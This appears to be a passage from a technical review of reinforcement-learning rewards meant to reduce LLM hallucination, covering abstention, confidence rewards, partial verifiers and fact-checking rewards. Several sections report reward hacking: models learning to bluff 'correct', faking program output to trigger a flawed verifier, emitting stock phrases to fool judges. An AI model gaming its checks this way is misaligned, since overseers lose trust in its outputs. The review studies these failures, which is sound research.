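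KARL trains in two stages to delay the pressure to abstain. In the first stage, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, under which a group containing only abstentions and wrong answers does not affect training. The other half use KARL's own reward, which preserves some abstentions. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward. The table gives results for the Llama model on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a biomedical question set it was not trained on.

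| | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | BioASQ: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

Gao and colleagues describe KARL as reducing hallucinations without sacrificing accuracy. That is true compared with the untrained model. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 4 points more right answers and 39 points fewer wrong ones, so about nine-tenths of the reduction in wrong answers came from abstention. Compared with right-or-wrong training, however, KARL gave 14 points fewer right answers on Natural Questions and 8 points fewer on BioASQ. The second stage accounts for part of this loss. A version without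 it got 50.6% of Natural Questions right and 31.4% wrong, so adding it cut wrong answers by 15 points and right answers by 8.

KARL keeps more right answers than the fixed reward but also gives more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, KARL is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. On BioASQ, the break-even point is about 3.4 times. A hospital might reasonably prefer the fixed reward, even though it made the model abstain on more than half of the questions.

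The extra wrong answers probably come from how KARL tests whether a model can answer a question. If even one answer in the group is right, abstaining scores as badly as being wrong. If a model makes eight attempts at a question, each with a 20% chance of being right, at least one will be right 83% of the time. KARL would therefore usually discourage abstention on a question that the model normally gets wrong.

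The first stage also needs some questions that reward abstention. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, and the final model still never abstained. A developer who adds credit for abstention after ordinary RLVR could have the same problem.

### How selective the abstentions were

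The easiest way to isolate the effect of abstention is to compare each model with a version trained on a right-or-wrong or two-valued reward. If the model abstained at random, the share of its abstentions that replaced wrong answers would only match that version's error rate. The last column gives this baseline.

| Reward and test | New abstentions that replaced wrong answers | If abstentions were random |
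|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, CRAG with documents | 84% | 40% |
| TruthRL, CRAG without documents | 91% | 57% |
| Penalty of 1, MATH | 86% | 11% |
| Penalty of 10, MATH | 25% | 11% |
| Penalty of 1, MedMCQA | 61% | 50% |
| Fixed three-valued, Natural Questions | 60% | 44% |
| KARL, Natural Questions | 67% | 44% |
| Fixed three-valued, BioASQ | 53% | 34% |
| KARL, BioASQ | 75% | 34% |

These are net figures, because training may also have changed which questions a model could answer. All of them are better than chance, so the models can to some extent distinguish questions they would answer correctly from those they would get wrong. They do this least well on the medical exam, where about four in ten new abstentions replaced a correct answer.

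### Why a model can get stuck abstaining

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for this collapse. Let s be the probability that a model attempts a question, p its chance of being right, and v the log-odds of attempting, which training adjusts. Two forces act on v:

force from the reward = s(1 − s) × [p − (1 − p)L]

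force from the reference copy = s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v)

Here v₀ is the reference copy's log-odds of attempting, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The forces from the reward and the penalty both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model attempts half of its questions, about 0.01 when it attempts 1%, and about 0.001 when it attempts 0.1%. As the model stops answering, the reward therefore does little to make it resume, and the penalty that should counter the drift weakens just as fast.

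This can happen only if answering everything loses points on average and the model is poor at treating easy and hard questions differently. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average and answering a hard one loses 1.8, so answering everything scores −0.6. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which scores 0.3. But if training lowers the attempt rate on both kinds together, the model drifts towards answering nothing. Its average reward then rises from −0.6 to 0, which looks like progress, while the share of questions it answers correctly falls from 60% to zero.

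GRPO can remove the effect of the chosen penalty because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. When attempts are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%.

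Che and colleagues report that, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began answering again. Their proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, in which the same weights determine both whether the model answers and what it says.

The experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues also show that collapse isn't always permanent. On easy logic puzzles, their penalty-10 model abstained 97% of the time around step 80 but only 10% of the time by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. These runs had no reference-copy penalty, so a model can collapse without one. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and none of the medical models was right more than 87% of the time on the questions it answered. Near-total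 abstention may therefore have been the best policy available to the penalty-10 medical model.

Che and colleagues discuss fixing this by reversing the direction of the reference-copy penalty, so that it grows without limit as the model's attempt rate approaches zero. They prefer to have the model answer every question and state its confidence, and to withhold low-confidence answers only after training. With the Brier score, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If a model reports 0% confidence on a question it has a 60% chance of getting right, the gradient is still 1.2, so the model can't get stuck at zero in the same way.

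### Adding a reward for confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the reward y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the combined Brier reward described earlier, minus a constant.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. One was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other task was a set of 15,000 maths problems. The table compares results on the training subject with averages over other sets of questions.

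| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

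After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error matches its error rate, at 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on other subjects, apparently because it states near-certainty about every answer. Adding a Brier term to the reward almost eliminates this overconfidence on HotpotQA and roughly halves it on other subjects, with little loss of accuracy. On those other subjects, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averages 21 points, which is too large for a lawyer or doctor to rely on the model's stated confidence.

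The Brier term lowers the stated confidence of many wrong answers, but doesn't replace them with right answers or abstentions. On HotpotQA, 37.9% of answers were wrong with the term and 37.0% without it. Lower confidence can still reduce hallucination, because an answer marked "20% sure" is hardly presented as fact, but only if the user sees the number or the developer withholds such answers. The developer would then also withhold some right answers, because the confidence separates right from wrong only moderately well, scoring 0.69 on HotpotQA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

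A developer can get much of this benefit without changing the model's reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct, which gave a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other subjects. The drawback is that the developer must train and run two models. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

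Damani and colleagues show that adding a logarithmic confidence score to the correctness reward can give a model a higher reward for a deliberate error than for an honest answer. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

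### Letting the user set the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that could serve users with different tolerances for error. They first put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. This failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty.

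Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result by putting the penalty in the prompt. Their model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points across penalties, versus 34 points across their separately trained models. Both results fit Moon's finding that models struggle to follow a stated threshold even after training on the rule.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence, used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, and withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the user's threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA.

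| | BeyondAIME accuracy | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.82 |
| With confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.10 |

On BeyondAIME, right-or-wrong training alone reached 36.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.56, so the confidence reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Wu and colleagues say their small model surpasses frontier models at mitigating hallucination. They measure how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when low-confidence answers are withheld, averaged over all confidence thresholds. The ratio improved by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started far ahead and still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

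The results on SimpleQA are less impressive than the claim that calibration transfers to new subjects suggests. With a threshold of 50%, the trained model would answer at least 40% of the questions wrongly and at most 6% correctly. The untrained model would answer at least 79% wrongly, so training roughly halved the errors, entirely through abstention. Wu and colleagues note that the trained model's calibration is similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's calibration error of 0.45 was also very high.

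### Direct abstention compared with a confidence threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained one model with the reward from Damani and colleagues, withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold for each penalty, and compared the results with those of their own models trained to abstain.

| Penalty (threshold) | Confidence: right | Wrong | Direct abstention: right | Wrong |
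|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50%) | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 (67%) | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 (83%) | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 (91%) | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% |

At a penalty of 10, direct abstention keeps far more correct answers than the confidence model does. Part of that gap may come from how that model states its confidence. Its results are the same at thresholds of 67% and 83% but change sharply at 91%, which suggests that it mostly uses a few round numbers. If it gives many answers a confidence of 90%, a threshold of 91% withholds all of them. Choosing the threshold by testing the model instead of using the formula could probably avoid some of this loss. A single confidence model also works for every penalty, while direct abstention needed a separate model for each.

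### Confidence in individual claims

All of these rewards score one short answer to a question, and none of the experiments counted invented references. Wu and colleagues came closest to scoring a longer answer by having their model state a confidence for each step of a maths solution. The verifier checked only the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. If they multiply them, ten steps at 80% give 11% overall. The overall confidence in a wrong solution can then be appropriately low even when the model is overconfident in every step. If they use the lowest step confidence instead, the model has to give at least one step a low confidence for the overall number to be low.

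The lowest-confidence method worked better. It raised the model's ability to tell right steps from wrong ones from 0.62 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and GPT-5 is the judge of each step. This works in maths because a false step usually makes the final answer wrong. But a legal answer can include an invented quotation and still give the correct holding. A model rewarded only for the holding would then get the most reward by stating 100% confidence in both.

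## Training when the verifier can confirm only some answers

The rewards for abstention and stated confidence relied on a verifier that could mark every answer right or wrong, but many verifiers can confirm only one kind of answer. If a model reviewing a Python function calls it faulty, it can supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can run that input to confirm the fault. If the model calls the function correct, no set of tests can confirm this, because the function might still fail on an untested input. The same asymmetry exists in legal research, where a model can support the claim that a later court overruled a decision by citing the later case, but no citation proves that a decision still stands.

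A developer who wants a model to recognise correct functions has to give some reward for the answer "correct". The model then also earns that reward when it answers "correct" for a faulty function whose fault the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when this teaches a model to call faulty programs correct. Such an answer, which they call a bluff, is a hallucination but not a fabrication.

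### When the unchecked answer pays better

Their reward is b for answering "correct" on any program, and r for answering "faulty" with a counterexample that the verifier accepts. A rejected counterexample earns nothing. Let p be the probability that a counterexample the model attempts is valid. On a faulty program, bluffing with "correct" always earns b, while attempting a counterexample earns pr on average.

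Suppose GRPO samples n answers about one faulty program, and k of them are bluffs. The group's expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

In any group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours attempts if pr is greater than b, and bluffs if b is greater. The table shows a group of four bluffs and four attempts, with p = 0.7 and r = 1.

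| Payment for "correct" (b) | Average payment for an attempt (pr) | Ratio pr/b | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the model can find a valid counterexample 70% of the time, but training still teaches it to stop looking for one. This is Chow's rule with the guaranteed reward given for bluffing instead of abstaining.

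The formulas leave out one step of standard GRPO, the division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov left it out of their training too. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold for one of their models from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't test this.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Four of their seven conditions use logic puzzles in place of code. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A proof can confirm that it does, and a complete list of everything that follows can confirm that it doesn't. The researchers deliberately give a reward of b for "it follows" even without a valid proof, so this answer corresponds to "correct" in code review. The puzzles are useful because the researchers can generate as many as they like and always know the answer.

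The puzzles need proofs two or three levels deep. At each depth, the researchers tested one model as it was and one they had first "sharpened" by training it with a reward for valid evidence only, which raised p. Two more conditions use code models. The last condition uses school maths problems with a penalty for wrong answers, so the guaranteed reward is for saying "I don't know", while the honest choice is to attempt an answer.

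A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and collapsed if it did so on at most 20%.

| Condition | p before training | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
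| Puzzles, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The researchers measured p before training and fitted nothing to the results, yet no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The prediction is still inexact. The gaps for code are wide, and in two conditions models with ratios slightly below 1 did not collapse, although the formula predicts they would.

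The maths condition also helps explain the runaway abstention described earlier. At a ratio of 0.78, both runs ended up abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

### Why a real check helps below the threshold

The formula treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. To test whether this explains the survivors below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control called a lottery. It gives any honest verdict a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the evidence is valid. The average reward at the start is the same as with the real verifier, but producing better evidence does not increase it.

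In nine matched pairs of runs on the puzzles at ratios below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed. With the real verifier, five runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

At a ratio of 0.95, the real verifier raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.07. Only about one point of that gain came from the model dropping the puzzles it found hard, and the rest was real improvement. But the improvement has to come before bluffs replace the attempts, because a model that has stopped attempting puzzles can't get better at them. All four verified runs at 0.95 first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. At 0.93, only one of two runs recovered.

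The researchers also recorded a prediction before finishing the runs on three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They gave each verified run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three verified runs recovered, but they ended 20% to 47% honest. The lottery runs ended at almost zero.

### Paying too little and paying too much

Runs just above the threshold get worse before they get better. "Correct" is a bluff on a faulty program but the right answer on a correct one, and a model has to learn both from the same training. As it learns to say "correct" about correct programs, the habit carries over to faulty ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this to the condition for honesty to rise:

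pr/b > 1 + κ

Here κ is how strongly correct programs push the model relative to faulty ones, and p now gives more weight to programs the model is still unsure about. κ was measured from the models' gradients. For both code models, honesty should rise from the start only if the ratio is above about 2.1. Once a model has settled on the correct programs, κ shrinks and the threshold returns to 1.

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of faulty programs that the Qwen model called faulty fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39%. Removing correct programs from the training data prevented this drop. After ten steps, the model called 92% of faulty programs faulty, compared with 26% when the data included both kinds. But by step 30, it also called every correct program faulty.

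A high reward for counterexamples has a similar side effect. The table shows the final results after 100 training steps, or 200 for Phi at a ratio of 1.25.

| Ratio | Qwen: faulty programs called faulty | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: faulty called faulty | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
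| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models call about half of the correct programs faulty. The verifier rejects all these false alarms, but the large reward for real counterexamples outweighs the rejections. The higher reward has therefore shifted the models' errors from faulty programs to correct ones. On an equal mix of the two, the Qwen model's verdicts are right 73% of the time before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi goes from 69.5% to 72% and back to 69.5%. Even the best ratio tested improved the verdicts only slightly, and a developer who measured only how many faults the model caught would have chosen a worse ratio.

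### Paying generously first

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for verified evidence and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1. In one run on two-level puzzles, they trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then lowered the reward to the level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.95. The model stayed at least 89% honest for another 100 steps, whereas honesty fell much further in models trained at 0.95 from the start.

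On three-level puzzles, sharpening served as the generous phase. Three runs then continued from the same sharpened model, at rewards that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92. Their honesty rate never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained at those rewards from the start. But sharpening had raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, so the sharpened model's ratio was 1.07. The schedule works by moving the model above the threshold before the reward falls.

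Rewarding only verified evidence is simpler where it is possible. The puzzle models stayed at least 90% honest under such a reward, because either answer to a puzzle can come with proof. In code review, the model would have no reason to call a program correct under this reward.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls everything correct may have lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may still have that ability but no longer show it in its output. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the two-level puzzle model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. The probe still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly, scoring 0.92 to 0.99, where chance is 0.5.

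After the collapse, the probe's scores for puzzles whose goal doesn't follow had moved towards "it follows", so its original cutoff misclassified between 55% and 98% of them. The scores for the two groups of puzzles stayed separate, however, and new probes fitted to the collapsed models were at least 97.5% accurate. The information needed for the right answer was therefore still inside the models, but training had changed how they used it. A better reward might then restore honest answers without teaching the task again. The verified runs that fell and recovered fit this explanation.

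All of this evidence comes from small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 30 to 200 steps. The puzzle results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the ratios in the table of conditions and all of the code results come from a single run each, and runs near the threshold can end differently by chance. The code task is partly artificial, because the researchers planted the faults and chose not to run the tests that would have caught them. The comparison between pr and b should apply to larger models, but nobody has shown that the threshold stays near 1 when larger models write long legal or medical answers.

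### When the verifier errs at random

Rewarding an unchecked "correct" rewards some wrong answers by design, and most verifiers also accept some by mistake. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where the verifier's mistakes are random. The average reward for a correct answer is then the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the average reward for a wrong answer is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The first share minus the second is Youden's J, the same quantity used to correct measured rates. GRPO makes correct answers more likely if J is positive, but makes wrong answers more likely if J is negative, because they then receive more reward on average.

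They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly changing the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the test problems.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
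| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effect of training reverses at J = 0, where a difference of ten percentage points in wrong acceptances separates a model that learns nothing from one that forgets nearly everything. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections.

Rad and colleagues also predict that when J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Their runs were too short to confirm this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

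### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Most verifiers make systematic errors rather than random ones. A verifier that accepts an invented citation because its format is right will accept others in the same format, and a model can learn to exploit this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for sums with decimals. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python".

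Gupta and Joshi report a resulting accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. The models trained with "Certainly" opened with "Certainly!" and mostly still reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote what looked like a program followed by its output, but the program was never run and the output was an arbitrary number, a hallucination they had learned from training with the faulty verifier.

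To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have earned from an accurate verifier. If the trigger is common at the start of training and is associated with worse answers, accuracy collapses. If it is common and associated with better answers, accuracy rises and then stalls, because nearly every answer soon earns the full reward. A rare trigger associated with worse answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

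The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of training results. When the verifier accepted sums within a margin on either side of the true value, accuracy stalled. Accepting sums on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the results were worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

Wrong rejections did less damage, even when a verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, after a delay. By the same reasoning, an incomplete legal register might mainly steer a model towards the cases it contains, while a verifier that accepts any well-formed citation would directly reward invented citations.

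Using an accurate verifier for one training step in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Mistakes in working verifiers

Planted triggers may exaggerate the danger. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models with a real set of tests, MBPP, which has about three tests per problem, and trained other copies of the same models with about 105 tests per problem. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems.

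The weak tests did reward faulty code. Of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger set, about half were actually wrong. But the model had already made the same mistakes before training, and they didn't become more common. A faulty program that happens to pass three tests has no simple feature, such as the word "python", that the model can repeat on the next problem. Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps, so a larger model might still learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

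Judging models seem easier to exploit than tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model trained as a judge did well on a fixed set of answers. But when it was used to train another model, the rewards it gave kept rising after about 450 iterations, while those from GPT-4o, a stronger judge, fell steeply.

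A stronger judge reduces the problem without removing it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge to decide which criteria on a list each answer met. The stronger of two judges agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time before training. During training, the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that this judge newly credited, and 19% to 28% of the scientific ones. These shares didn't grow, so the models were probably not getting better at fooling the judge, but about a fifth of the apparent medical progress was false.

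Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. Zhang found that sampling answers from the untrained model predicted well which problems would later reward wrong code, but not how much harm would follow. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models against verifiers weakened in seven ways. An audit of each verifier, together with a short trial run, predicted what kind of failure would follow. This result is compatible with Egashira and colleagues' warning about initial error rates, because the audit also measured whether the verifier was too generous or too strict.

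### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers by watching the training itself. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a model's answers, and 30% of the accepted ones are wrong, so 35% of all answers are both accepted and correct. After training, it accepts 80%, and 60% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen to 32%. The developer would have seen the same answers, verdicts and updates if every accepted answer had been correct, because correctness affects the training only through the verifier.

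The proof rules out any automatic alarm that relies on the verifier's verdicts, and any adjustment based on those verdicts that would be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct answers. A developer can still read the answers and notice that something is wrong, since a reader has knowledge that the verifier lacks.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The task was to replace digits according to a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

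As a remedy, they tested auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they were actually correct. Each update then includes a correction that makes the audited errors less likely. They designed the correction to leave the overall acceptance rate growing as before, so that correct answers replace the errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were.

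Auditing a quarter of the answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, which is encouraging. But every error in this task was of the same kind, so a few examples could represent the rest. Legal answers contain many kinds of error, and correcting false quotations might do little to reduce misdescribed holdings. The audits were also always right, while a lawyer or a stronger model checking real answers would sometimes be wrong.

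## Training with fact-checkers and reference lookups as the reward

A fact-checker can judge each claim in a long answer separately, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for the whole answer, so the developer has to combine the verdicts. The obvious way is to penalise the share of claims that are false. If an answer makes 20 claims and four are false, the penalty is based on a share of 20%.

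| Change to the answer | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Correct two false claims | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Add 20 safe, trivial claims | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Keep only the five safest claims | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Padding the answer gets the same reward as correcting two of its four errors, even though all four remain. Shortening the answer gets the highest reward but removes 11 true claims. Reference lookups can be exploited in a similar way, because they accept a real paper even when it is on the wrong subject.

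### Checking medical claims during training

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The company trained its previous model, M2, against lists of criteria for a good answer. Once M2 met most of the criteria, training pushed it to earn the few remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which made hallucinations more likely. For M3, the team kept the criteria, which give each answer a task score between 0 and 1, and added a fact-checker.

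The fact-checker starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims. It replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, removes repeats, and ignores wrong options merely quoted from a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 was too slow to do this during training, so the team taught an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model finds 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds. The other 27% go unchecked, so the model being trained can get them wrong without losing any reward.

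Another model then searches clinical guidelines and similar sources until it has enough evidence, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. One training step can produce thousands of claims, so to save time the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for later claims with the same or nearly the same meaning. This cuts outside searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the system can treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. It could then give a claim with the wrong dose the verdict it stored for the correct one.

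### A penalty that is harder to game

The team compared three rewards, starting from the same partly trained model. With the task score alone, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the share of hallucinated claims from that score lowered the rate, but the model's medical performance fell sharply, which the team attributes to excessive caution. Their own reward reduced the rate to about 3.5% and kept most of the performance.

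That reward changes the penalty in two ways. It groups claims that mean nearly the same thing and counts each group once, so repeating a true claim in other words no longer dilutes the errors. It also gives each claim a weight, equal to its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer:

fact penalty = total weight of refuted and uncertain claims / total weight of all claims

The team says this weighting concentrates the penalty on core errors, but similarity to a sentence is a poor measure of medical importance. A trivial claim with a sentence to itself could get a higher weight than a wrong dose inside a long sentence. A model could still pad its answer with distinct true claims.

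To discourage the model from saying less, the team made the size of the penalty depend on the task score:

reward = task score − g × fact penalty

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85)))

The factor g is close to 0 for task scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95. Hallucinations therefore barely reduce the reward for a low-scoring answer, and the model can learn to give complete answers before the penalty takes effect. The table shows the rewards for two answers, one with a fact penalty of 4% and one with 20%.

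| Task score | g | Reward, 4% penalty | Reward, 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

As the last column shows, if a fifth of the weighted claims are bad, improving the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the reward, so training would favour the less complete answer. This can happen whenever the fact penalty is above 8%. The model's average without the fact-checker is close to that threshold, so the problem probably affected some answers early in training. It largely disappears at the rates M3 ended up with.

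### What the 3.5% means

The team tested M3 on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, where graders score the model's answers against criteria written by doctors. The team also ran a fact-checker on the answers.

| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the fact-checking reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
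| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The headline rate counts an uncertain claim as half a hallucination, so M3's is 2.45% + ½ × 2.07% = 3.5%. The team describes this as the lowest rate of any model it compared. GPT-5.2 has slightly fewer refuted claims, so M3 beats it only because M3 has fewer uncertain ones. Under the definition used here, which counts uncertain claims in full, training lowered M3's rate from 8.3% to 4.5%.

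The test uses a stronger version of the training verifier. GPT-5 extracts the claims, and the system runs a new search for each one instead of reusing old verdicts. The test therefore covers many claims that the small extractor missed, and it avoids the confusion over doses. This is good evidence that hallucinations did not simply shift to claims that the training verifier missed because of those two shortcuts. But the search and labelling work the same way as in training, so if M3 learned to write false claims that this verifier accepts, the test would accept them too. The team reports no human check of the final verdicts.

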